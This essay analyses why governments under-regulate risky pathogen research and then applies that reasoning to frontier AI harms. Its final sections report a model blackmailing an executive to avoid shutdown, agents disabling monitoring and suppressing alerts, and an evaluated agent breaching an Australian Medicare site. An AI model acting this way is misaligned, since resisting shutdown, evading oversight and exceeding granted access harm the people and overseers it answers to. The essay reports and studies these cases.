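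For a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, this ambiguity hardly matters. The definition only requires harm to pass a threshold, and a pandemic that overwhelmed American hospitals would pass it without counting any foreign deaths. But suppose an experiment made a plant virus more destructive to cassava, which is a staple food for hundreds of millions of people in Africa but which American farmers hardly grow. An escape could cause a famine with little direct effect on the United States. Whether the policy banned the experiment might depend on how officials interpreted the ambiguous phrase.

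### Objections and progress

ASM supports strong oversight but objects to much of the policy. It argues that the definitions are too broad, that the line between banned research and research that needs review is unclear, and that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research. He also called the policy a step towards bringing other countries up to American standards (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

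The complaint about the unclear line is justified. The policy bans research that has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes, and requires review of research that "could potentially" produce one. Elsewhere it defines a potential outcome as one that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", but it gives no figures for any of these terms. A researcher who thinks an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible cannot tell which rule applies. Because the whole institution could lose five years of funding, many researchers will probably avoid experiments that the policy allows.

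It is harder to judge how much the country loses if they do. ASM represents people whose work the policy restricts, so it has an interest in stressing the benefits of that work. GAO found no broad agreement on how far this kind of research had directly led to vaccines or treatments, though the research had taught scientists more about how pathogens infect people and cause disease. The evidence was thin, since GAO's search for publications from 2019 to 2024 found only 11 relevant ones, seven of which were commentaries.

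Like the government, ASM argues from the national interest, warning about Americans' health and the country's ability to respond to infectious disease. They disagree about how likely an accident is and how useful the research is, but neither relies much on what would happen to people abroad.

The policy set these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Agencies set up the national review body |
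| 17 November 2026 | Departments publish the list of entities of concern, and agencies issue guidance to institutions |
| 16 January 2027 | Institutions create their own review committees, and agencies add the new terms to grants and contracts |

The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days, until January, to issue guidance, but a later part gives them 120. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120-day deadline.

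By early December 2026 there was no clear public sign that agencies had completed the tasks due in October and November. A newsletter by the law firm Jones Day (2026), published on 17 November, summarises the policy without mentioning any steps to carry it out. Agencies may still have met the deadlines without attracting attention. Any delay matters to researchers because, under the NIH notice, the projects flagged in 2025 stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. Some of these projects could be safe and useful, and they have now waited more than a year for a review.

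### Why a funding ban is weak evidence about motives

The policy states that the benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks, but it gives no estimate of the chance of an accident, the number of deaths or the value of the research. It also does not explain why the balance was different in 2024. The ban therefore does not prove that the American government finally weighed the harm to its own people and acted on it.

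Politics after COVID-19 is another possible explanation. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from an accident in a laboratory or during research. The Democratic minority thought a natural origin was also plausible. When NIH cut funding in 2025, the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* described it as a type of research that some people blamed for the pandemic. A government can respond to that anger with a ban even if it has not calculated the risk. The United States Government also lists restoring public trust in research as one of the policy's aims.

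The two explanations are compatible, since a government can adopt a good rule for political reasons. COVID-19 showed how much a pandemic can harm the United States, which is a good reason to regulate laboratories more strictly even if the virus came from an animal. The Biden administration had also decided to widen oversight, so the change was not purely partisan.

The government's choice of measures is more informative than the fact that it acted. A government that had carefully counted the harm to its own people would probably begin with cheap precautions such as weekly testing of laboratory staff. The policy requires training and lists cybersecurity and limits on physical access among its safeguards, but it does not require testing, although other biosafety rules could. Even so, a policy that bans some experiments outright but omits such a cheap precaution doesn't look like the result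 of a careful national calculation.

### How American regulators treat harm abroad

The second prediction can be checked against Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on how federal agencies should analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations. The 2003 version sets out something close to a national calculation, in which agencies should focus on costs and benefits to citizens and residents of the United States and report any likely effects beyond the country's borders separately.

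In November 2023 the Biden administration revised the circular. The main analysis would still usually focus on Americans, but agencies could include effects on foreigners living abroad if, for example, those effects helped estimate hard-to-measure effects on Americans, counting them might encourage other countries to regulate the same problem, or the law required it. Most of these reasons appeal to American interests, so the revision gave agencies more freedom to count foreign harm without telling them that foreigners matter equally.

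A January 2025 executive order directed the budget office to replace the 2023 version of the guidance with the 2003 version, which now applies again.

The difference could decide whether an agency adopts a precaution. In the earlier example, a measure costs $20 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected harm, 4% of it at home. Under the 2003 version, the main analysis would show benefits of $4 million and costs of $20 million, and the other $96 million would appear in a separate part of the report. Under the 2023 version, the agency could argue that adopting the measure would encourage other countries to do the same, and so put the full $100 million in the main analysis.

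An official can still consider foreign harm that is reported separately. In this example, an official who gave it more than a sixth of the weight of harm at home would still adopt the measure, but would have to defend a regulation whose main analysis showed a net loss of $16 million a year.

The two versions also differ in how they treat harm at home. The 2003 version recommends discounting future benefits at 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 version used 2% as its main rate. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of $646 billion in benefits to Americans uses the 7% rate. At 2% it would be about $1.04 trillion, enough to cover the $1 trillion measure that they thought the United States should not pay for alone. The discount rate can therefore change a decision even when the analysis leaves out foreigners.

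Circular A-4 has probably had little direct effect on pathogen research so far, because it applies to major regulations and most American controls on this research are conditions attached to grants. It would matter more if Congress passed the law that the July policy calls for and an agency then had to write regulations for private laboratories.

The circular supports the second prediction, but only for one country and one kind of decision. It shows how officials are supposed to present harm abroad, though a president or Congress can still give that harm more weight.

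### What countries have agreed together

Countries have accepted some shared responsibility for laboratory accidents. In May 2005, a year after the Beijing SARS outbreak, WHO's member states voted at the World Health Assembly to ask governments to improve laboratory safety. A few weeks earlier, WHO had announced that an American company had sent an influenza strain from the 1957 pandemic to several thousand laboratories in 18 countries in routine test kits. Few people born after 1968 had any immunity to that strain. Laboratories destroyed the samples, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

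The assembly returned to the subject in 2024 with a resolution on managing biological risks in laboratories. It urges governments to strengthen their national rules, training and oversight, and asks WHO to help with guidance and technical support. The resolution is not legally binding and does not set a level of risk that every country must meet.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the assembly adopted in May 2025, goes further because it is a treaty. Its provisions on preventing pandemics include managing biological risks in laboratories to prevent accidental exposure, misuse and the release of pathogens. But countries carry out these duties in line with their own laws and capacities, and the treaty gives WHO no authority to change national laws or order a government to adopt a policy. The treaty opens for signature only after countries agree on an annex about sharing pathogen samples and the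 benefits from them, and it takes effect only after 60 ratifications.

The United States announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025 and stayed out of the final negotiations. So when its officials asked other countries in 2026 to end dangerous gain-of-function research, they did so outside the main body where countries discuss laboratory safety.

Neither the resolution nor the treaty gives one country a say in whether another approves a dangerous experiment, and neither provides for international inspections of laboratories or compensation for victims abroad. A government can comply with both and still consider only the harm to its own people when choosing its precautions.

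But these weak agreements do not show that governments are indifferent to harm abroad. Even selfish governments have reason to want a binding treaty, as the earlier example with 25 identical countries showed, so the absence of one suggests that other obstacles matter too. Governments may doubt that others would keep their promises, or may not want foreign inspectors in their laboratories, some of which do secret work on defence against biological weapons.

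## Separating neglect of foreign harm from other causes of weak oversight

A government that ignored harm abroad would probably have weak laboratory rules, but a government that cared equally about everyone might have them too. The agency that funds research may also police it. Voters may reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preventing one. Officials may believe that accidents are very unlikely, or fear that strict rules would only move the work to another country. Each of these causes could weaken rules even if nobody discounted harm to foreigners, and each would do so in somewhat different places.

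### Agencies that fund the research they police

In December 2015 three Stanford scholars argued in *Science* that a senior official, such as a special assistant to the president, should oversee risky biology. One of them, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, told the trade magazine Lab Manager that this was needed because NIH tries both to promote research and to stop dangerous research, and the two aims sometimes conflict. Fukuyama thought the United States had too much regulation in general but made an exception for risky biology.

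Some reviews are more than a formality despite the conflict. According to the National Academies' summary of a 2016 symposium, Lawrence Kerr of HHS said that a panel from several agencies had approved some proposals for risky influenza research in full and rejected individual experiments in others. The funding agency then made the final decision on the proposals that passed.

How a government divides its budget may affect oversight as much as its aims do. Farquhar and colleagues point out that research institutions receive a hidden subsidy, because the government will pay for most of the damage if something goes wrong. The money comes from disaster-response agencies, which have little say in which experiments go ahead. So the harm can be external to the agency that funds the research even when all of it occurs within the country.

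If oversight is weak mainly because the same body promotes and regulates the research, rules should be weak for purely domestic hazards too, and they should improve when a separate body takes over. Congress was worried about this conflict in nuclear power in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry.

### Voters who reward relief

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party did better where relief spending rose. Lasting differences between counties could not explain this, because the paper looked at changes within each county. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points of the county's vote, and each extra vote cost about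 $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated its value in these steps:

1. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this reduction was worth about $49.4 million.
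3. The 1% rise cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle.
4. The protection lasts beyond one cycle but wears out. With depreciation of 6% a year and interest of 4%, all the future savings from a dollar are worth about $15 today.

The standard error in the first step alone puts the 95% range for the $15 estimate at roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and governments probably paid for the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would achieve less. But even $3 would be a good return, and federal spending on preparedness was falling relative to relief, from 28 cents per dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election.

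All the damage in this study was American. A democracy can therefore neglect prevention badly when no foreigner is at risk.

Healy and Malhotra also found that spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters were not simply forgetful. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not collective help such as clearing debris. Laboratory safety is also a collective benefit, and it is harder to see.

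Prevention can be popular when the danger is vivid. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure passed even in Los Angeles and Orange County, which most of the work would not directly protect. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the attacks of September 2001 as another example of popular prevention, though possibly an excessive one.

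A later study of public attitudes suggests that better information might help. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), the political scientist Michael Bechtel says people oppose such spending because they lack information or have misconceptions about the advantages of preparedness, not because they lack experience with disasters.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of laboratory rules, which cost taxpayers little. But if voters behave the same way, governments will tighten the rules after a frightening accident and prefer visible measures, such as a ban on dangerous experiments, to measures that get less news coverage, such as weekly staff testing.

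### Confidence in safety and fear of losing the work

If an accident at a good laboratory is as unlikely as Fouchier calculated, a government that adds few rules is not making a mistake. Officials may believe such figures because the people who know most about the experiments are usually the ones who do them. Megan Palmer, another of the Stanford scholars, warned that scientific self-governance without outside checks could lead to a "culture of invincibility".

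Habit, like confidence, can leave oversight weak. Farquhar and colleagues note that ordinary biosafety rules work well for harm to laboratory staff and the surrounding community, which used to be most of the risk in biology. A country may keep rules that suited those older hazards without deciding to ignore harm abroad.

Officials who had thought carefully about the chance of an accident would learn from accidents abroad, since a safeguard that fails in Beijing could also fail in Maryland. But the United States took eight years to list the SARS virus as a controlled agent. Inattention seems to explain this delay better than a considered belief that the risk was low.

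Fear of losing research is different, because a government may allow an experiment it thinks is dangerous. Fukuyama worried about a kind of arms race in which countries accept risks so that others do not get ahead. At the 2016 symposium, Michael Callahan of Massachusetts General Hospital said that gain-of-function research was already happening around the world, outside American and European rules.

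This fear might lead even a government that gave equal weight to harm at home and abroad to allow an experiment that would otherwise move to another country. But the argument applies only to rules costly enough to make researchers leave. Few laboratories would move abroad to avoid staff tests assumed to cost $104,000 a year.

### Foot-and-mouth disease

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, pigs and sheep but rarely infects people. When the virus escapes from a laboratory, the main victims are farmers in the same country, who lose animals and export markets. The home share of harm is therefore close to 100%, so a government that neglected only foreign harm should still handle this virus with great care.

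American law did so for decades. A 1948 provision in *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, passed while Mexico was fighting a large outbreak, authorised research on the disease but banned the live virus from the American mainland. A laboratory could keep the virus only on a coastal island that was surrounded by water deep enough for ships and had no tunnel to the shore. The government chose Plum Island, off Long Island in New York.

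Congress relaxed the ban on mainland work with foot-and-mouth virus in 1990, letting the agriculture secretary permit such work if it was necessary and in the public interest. In 2008 it ordered a permit for one successor to the Plum Island laboratory, and the government chose a site in Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2010 that the government's data implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and infect animals outside within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. After design changes, the Department of Homeland Security put the chance at 0.11% in 2012, but outside reviewers again doubted its estimate. Estimates of accident risk can evidently differ by a factor of hundreds even when nearly all the harm is domestic.

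No such statute has kept pandemic viruses off the mainland, and the American stock of smallpox is in Atlanta. Yet a pandemic would harm Americans far more than foot-and-mouth disease would, even if they bore only a small share of the global harm. The $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19 is 320 times the highest figure for foot-and-mouth disease. The difference in regulation therefore doesn't show that the United States protected its farmers because the harm was American and neglected pandemics because most of the harm was foreign.

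Once probability is taken into account, national self-interest explains the stricter law for foot-and-mouth disease only if a laboratory pandemic is very unlikely. For foot-and-mouth disease, a 70% chance over 50 years is about 2.4% a year, which gives an expected loss of $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate gives an expected loss of $1.6 billion a year from one laboratory's pandemic risk. If these figures are right, a country acting in its own interest would have taken at least as much care with an enhanced influenza virus as with a disease of cattle. Klotz's figure gives a pandemic loss of only $1.6 million a year, which would justify the stricter law for foot-and-mouth disease.

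The organisation of potential victims is probably a better explanation. Livestock farmers know in advance that an accident would cost them money, and they have associations to lobby for them. A pandemic could harm anyone, but few people join a group to prevent one. Researchers are the best-organised group in the dispute over enhanced pathogens, as ASM's protest to NIH showed. The 1948 ban also caused little disruption, because it put one government laboratory on an island and closed no existing field of university research.

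Britain had similar reasons to be careful. A foot-and-mouth epidemic in 2001, which did not come from a laboratory, led to the slaughter of more than 6 million animals and cost the country about £8 billion. In 2007 the virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey, where a publicly funded research institute and a commercial vaccine producer shared a drainage system. The virus leaked from old pipes into the soil, and vehicles probably carried contaminated mud to a farm. The outbreak reached eight farms and cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry more than £100 million.

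The institute, the company and the agriculture department knew that the pipes were old and had discussed replacing them for several years, but nobody had provided the money. The department licensed work with the virus and was one of the institute's main customers, so Pirbright also had the conflict of interest that Fukuyama described at NIH.

Farquhar and colleagues report that prosecutors could not show negligence by either organisation. Both worked with the strain that escaped and used the same drains, which helps to explain why. Some farmers whose animals had stayed healthy also sued over income they lost when the government stopped the movement of livestock. The High Court rejected their claim in 2009 because English negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses.

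Neglect of foreigners cannot explain this failure, because the harm fell at home. The country had also just lived through a far worse epidemic, and the farmers were well organised. A government can fail to pay for even cheap protection for its own people when several bodies share responsibility for it. This accident shows that such failures can happen even when nearly all the harm falls at home, though one case cannot show how common they are.

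Organised victims may be better at getting strict laws than at keeping them effective. Farmers, for example, can tell whether the law allows a virus on the mainland, but they cannot easily inspect a laboratory's drains.

### Small countries and large ones

If the home share drove policy, small countries would have weaker rules than large ones. In the invented example from the earlier section on spending, a country with 4% of the harm spends $4.8 million a year on precautions at one laboratory. With the other figures unchanged, a country with Canada's 0.5% of the world's population would spend about $1.8 million, and one with the Netherlands' 0.2% would spend about $0.5 million.

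The available comparisons concern dual-use research, meaning research that others could misuse to cause harm. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on outbreak preparedness, found that 94% had no national oversight of such research. Nearly every country, large or small, is in the same position, so we can infer little from the score about the effect of size.

The Global BioLabs project looked at a more relevant group, the countries with a biosafety level 4 laboratory. In 2021 it counted 23, including countries whose laboratories were still planned or under construction. Only the United States, Canada and Australia had national policies on dual-use research. Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had some oversight, for instance through research funders.

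Canada and Australia together have less than 1% of the world's people. Canada requires a licence for work with dangerous human pathogens whoever pays for it, whereas the United States leaves much private research outside its policies. Denmark, which has about 6 million people, passed a law in 2008 that requires licences for certain biological materials and related technology. These cases are the opposite of what we would expect if countries with a smaller home share regulated less.

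The Netherlands was also stricter than the United States in one respect. European Union law requires a licence to export certain pathogens, or the technology to develop them, but exempts basic scientific research and information that is already public. In 2012 the Dutch government decided that Fouchier needed a licence to send his H5N1 paper to *Science*, whose offices are in Washington. He applied under protest and received the licence that April.

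Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. A court in Haarlem sided with the government in 2013, partly because it thought the research had a practical aim and so was not basic science. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set aside that judgment on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientist needs a licence to publish. American export controls do not restrict information published in the course of fundamental research, as Epstein, then at the Department of Homeland Security, told the 2016 symposium.

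Export controls are mainly meant to stop dangerous goods and knowledge from reaching people who might use them abroad, so the Dutch government was enforcing a rule that protects foreigners at least as much as its own people. Farquhar and colleagues note that the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, has a "no undercut" principle, which might oblige every member to block a publication if one did. But the dispute was about misuse of a paper, not an accident in Rotterdam, and the government eventually allowed publication.

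This comparison of countries is a very weak test. It covers few countries, and most of the small ones with strict rules are rich and have effective governments. The scores record whether a policy exists, which is easier to check than whether anyone enforces it, and they go out of date quickly. China's biosecurity law, for example, took effect only in April 2021. A country that does no dangerous research also has little reason to write rules for it.

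In theory, a country's size makes no difference to whether it approves a project if its shares of the benefit and the harm are equally small, so the prediction that small countries are laxer applies mainly to precautions they fund themselves. Even for those precautions, foreign money complicates the comparison, because Fouchier's laboratory worked under American funding conditions and received American inspectors. The scores can still rule out a strong and simple relationship in which the smallest countries always have the weakest rules.

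### Pollution near borders

Researchers have isolated the neglect of outsiders more clearly by studying river pollution. A town that releases sewage upstream of its own residents harms them, but if it releases the sewage just before the river leaves its territory, it mostly harms its neighbours. We would therefore expect a government that counts only harm to its own residents to allow more pollution near its downstream border.

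The economist Hilary Sigman tested this between countries in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers*, a 2001 working paper published in final form in 2002. It compares international rivers with rivers that stay inside one country, using United Nations monitoring data. The results suggested that free-riding may substantially increase pollution in international rivers. But they changed when Sigman adjusted for general differences between countries, so part of the apparent effect may come from other characteristics of the countries that share rivers.

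Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) avoided this problem in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* by using borders that moved. Brazil's counties often split, and their number rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. After a split, a new border could end up near a monitoring station that had been in the middle of a county, although the river and the station had not moved. The data include 5,989 measurements from 372 pairs of stations.

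They measured biochemical oxygen demand, which rises with sewage because it is the amount of oxygen microbes use to break down waste in the water. It increased by 1.5% to 3% for every kilometre closer to the downstream border, and faster near the border. At a constant rate, it would rise by 16% to 34% over ten kilometres. Each additional border the river crossed raised biochemical oxygen demand by 3%.

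Satellite images of lights at night suggested that this happened because local authorities allowed more people to settle near the river in the downstream part of the county, often in places without sewers. The pattern did not exist before a county split, so it is unlikely that the new borders merely followed existing pollution. The effects were smaller where neighbouring counties could coordinate more easily.

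Other studies point the same way:

- Lipscomb and Mobarak report Sigman's finding that when American states took over enforcement of water rules from the federal government, water quality downstream of them fell by 4%.
- Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, found more large dams some distance upstream of foreign countries, and some evidence that treaties and international financing reduce the effect.
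- EPIC's *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers*, a seminar summary from a University of Chicago institute, describes more than 3,000 mergers of Chinese townships. When a merger moved a polluting firm from the border to the centre, the firm received lower subsidies and paid higher taxes.

Economic ties between countries do not seem to help much. Sigman (2002), in *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, found less pollution in rivers shared by countries that trade more with each other, but the effect was small and depended on how the analysis was done.

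These studies show that governments neglect people outside their borders, even when those people are citizens of the same country. They do not show how large the effect is for laboratories. A government can put a polluting factory where the river carries almost all of the harm across the border, but no location for a laboratory would keep a pandemic virus out of its own population. Americans would still bear roughly 4% of the very large harm from a pandemic that began in an American laboratory.

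The comparison with sewage pollution could understate or overstate how much neglect of foreign harm weakens laboratory oversight. Governments might neglect foreign victims more in the case of laboratories, because the origin of a pandemic may remain in dispute, whereas people downstream know where the sewage comes from and can complain or negotiate. But a health minister who allows a dangerous experiment also puts all of the country's own voters at risk, while a mayor who allows pollution at the edge of the county endangers few local voters.

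### How much the foreign share can explain

The table compares the five possible causes with the evidence. "Fits" means we would expect the observation if that cause were at work, and a dash means the observation is little evidence for or against it.

| Observation | Foreign harm ignored | Funder also polices | Voters reward relief | Accidents thought unlikely | Fear of losing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
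| Britain left Pirbright's drains unrepaired | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Partly fits | Does not fit |
| High-containment laboratories do not routinely test staff | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Governments tighten rules after accidents at home | Fits | – | Fits | Fits | – |
| The United States was slow to react to SARS in Beijing | Fits | – | Fits | Does not fit | – |
| Canada and Australia have policies that larger countries lack | Does not fit | – | – | – | – |
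| American budget guidance reports harm abroad separately | Fits | – | – | – | – |
| River pollution rises towards borders | Fits | – | – | – | – |

No single cause explains all of these cases. The best evidence that governments neglect foreign harm comes from rivers and general budget rules. But the failures closest to laboratory work, the drains and the missing tests, would have been worth fixing for the country's own sake.

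In the spending example, a government with a 4% share that followed the national calculation would reduce the risk to 1 in 277,000 per laboratory-year. If the actual risk is higher, ignoring harm to foreigners cannot be the whole explanation. The next table uses that figure to divide the excess harm (the expected harm above the level that would be best for the world) between this cause and others.

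| Actual risk per laboratory-year | Excess harm per year worldwide | Part explained by counting only harm at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $999 million | $35 million (3%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $99 million | $35 million (35%) |
| 1 in 1 million | $8.6 million | $8.6 million (100%) |

The foreign share explains all of the excess harm from a fairly safe laboratory but little of the excess from a dangerous one. If the risk is already below 1 in 6.9 million, the global optimum in the example, there is no excess harm to explain.

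This division is too simple if the causes interact. Suppose officials ignore foreign harm and also believe that accidents are ten times less likely than they are. They will then accept a risk of about 1 in 28,000, with expected worldwide harm of $361 million a year. Correcting only the mistaken belief would reduce that harm to $36 million, while correcting only the neglect of foreign harm would reduce it to $14 million. Either correction alone removes at least 90% of the excess, so neither cause can be singled out as responsible for most of it.

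Counting foreign harm helps only if someone is already weighing harm. At Pirbright, the institute, the company and the department all had reason to repair the drains, and considering the harm to foreign farmers as well would probably not have made any of them pay for the work.

Neglect of foreign harm is therefore probably only a minor reason why cheap precautions are missing, since a competent government would require them to protect its own people. It may well be the main reason why governments do not pay for expensive precautions at laboratories that are already fairly safe, though nobody has tested this directly.

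## Estimating who would be harmed by a frontier AI failure

A virus that escapes from a laboratory has to infect people nearby before it can reach the rest of the world. Harm from frontier AI doesn't have to start near the developer. A model being tested in California can damage a computer system in Australia without harming any Californian, and a worse failure might harm everyone at once. An analyst therefore has to estimate the home country's share of the harm separately for each kind of harm. The table does this for the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based.

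| Kind of harm | Who suffers it | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of AI worldwide | Everyone | About 4%, the American share of world population |
| Someone uses AI to make a pandemic pathogen | People in every country | About 4% to 6% of deaths, if the pandemic resembles COVID-19 |
| An AI system breaks into computers | Owners and users of those computers | Anything from 0% to 100% |
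| A chatbot gives dangerous advice | Its users and people around them | Depends on where the users live |

The second kind needs no new estimate, because a virus spreads the same way whether or not its maker had help from AI. Harm from chatbots is the most familiar to regulators. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. Loss of control and computer break-ins are harder to compare with laboratory accidents.

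### Losing control of AI worldwide

People would lose control of AI if AI systems acted against human wishes and nobody could stop or correct them. Andrew Leigh's lecture on human extinction, published by the Australian Treasury, explains why some researchers think this could happen. Developers cannot specify everything people care about when they train a system, so it may end up pursuing an objective that differs from what they wanted. A system can achieve almost any objective more easily if it has more resources and keeps running. A capable enough system might therefore gather resources and resist correction, without any ill will towards humans.

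Leigh cites a simulation by Anthropic, another American AI company. In it, a model that handled a firm's email discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Most other leading models also chose blackmail most of the time in the same scenario. The scenario was artificial, so the result shows that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary use.

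Newer evidence comes from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. According to the Associated Press, California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The company later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Evading one company's monitoring is still far less than defeating every human attempt to regain control.

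Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, and the published estimates Leigh reports range from zero to 20% or more. The largest survey he cites asked 2,778 AI researchers about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and between 41% and 51% gave a figure above 10%. The effect of the wording suggests that many of these opinions are loosely held. The researchers also answered in 2023, before the agents of 2026 existed.

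*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) challenges the assumption in most economic work on the subject that a superintelligent system with the wrong objectives would harm humans. The paper argues that economists should also ask what incentives such a system would have to help humans. If those incentives were strong, humans could lose control of it without a catastrophe. But nobody has built such a system, so it would be risky to rely on this argument.

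If loss of control killed everyone, about 4% of the dead would be American, but the United States would lose its entire population. Even a 1% chance of this outcome amounts to about 3.4 million expected American deaths.

The share of harm that falls abroad could be quite different if some people kept control of the AI. Leigh warns that a government or company with far better AI than anyone else might gain overwhelming power. The harm would then fall on whoever it chose to dominate, at home or abroad.

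### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

A country's selfish interest in preventing extinction could justify very large spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. This is the spending decision described earlier, not the approval decision, so how countries divide AI's benefits does not matter.

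The model has one typical person, who divides income between consumption now and a better chance of surviving. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period of several years. If people spend x on safety, the remaining risk is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·exp(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the largest fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how well the spending works. The formula has the same exponential shape as the one for laboratory precautions, except that some risk remains no matter how much people spend.

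In the baseline case, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The risk of extinction is 1% over the next ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it.
2. An American life is worth $10 million, which is about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000.
3. The typical person is 40 and has 40 years left. By the time the risk arrives only 30 will remain, so the value falls to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is about 120 times yearly consumption.
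4. Removing the half of the risk that can be removed is therefore worth 0.5% of 120, or 0.6 years of income.
5. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.
6. People should keep spending until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. They reach that point at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

For the United States, 15.8% of GDP is roughly $4.5 trillion a year. Spending that much would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This share assumes that people value only their own survival. If they also valued one future generation as large as the present one, it would rise to 29.5%.

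The result is large mainly because the value of life is high relative to income. To someone who values their life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than American GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

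The fifth step has the least evidence behind it. Nobody knows how much risk a country would remove by spending a year's GDP on AI safety, so Jones tries many values. If it removed only 20% of the removable risk, the best level of spending would fall to 7.2% of GDP. If it removed 80%, the best level would also fall, to 12.5%, because people could become reasonably safe by spending less.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the main assumptions, with the risk ranging from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations people should spend at least 1% of GDP, but in 33% they should spend nothing. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and the available measures work badly. For example, with a risk of 0.1% and the other baseline values unchanged, even the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit.

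In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Even at a risk of about 1%, which they associate with the AI researcher and prominent sceptic Yann LeCun, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction. However, their comparison assumes that the payment removes the danger completely. Real safety measures might not, so the figure is an upper limit on what those measures are worth.

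Jones's model also has only one population and one GDP, so it can't show one country leaving the cost to others. Suppose that removing half of the removable risk would require spending a year of world GDP, and that people everywhere value their lives at the same multiple of their consumption. The world as a whole should then spend 15.8% of its GDP. But a country that produces a quarter of world output, close to the American share, would spend only about 1.5% of its own GDP if it acted alone and considered only its own people. On the same terms, a country that produces less than about 24% of world output would spend nothing.

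If a year of American GDP were enough, the United States would want to spend the full 15.8% alone. Jones's finding shows that people can have a selfish reason to pay for AI safety even if they ignore future generations, but whether one country has a selfish reason to pay alone depends on how much safety its money can buy. Shulman and Thornley's package, which also covers AI, would cost the United States far less than Jones's baseline.

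### The breach of an Australian Medicare website

Harm done through computer networks can fall entirely on other countries from the start, because distance hardly affects which computers an AI system can reach. The clearest case so far began on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model at the time.

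The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the company as saying the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But all the direct harm fell on Australia, so the American home share was zero.

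Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out as a timeline, show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
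| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the website offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public a few days later. The agency had gone 12 weeks without knowing anything had happened. OpenAI knew for the last four of those weeks and had not told the agency.

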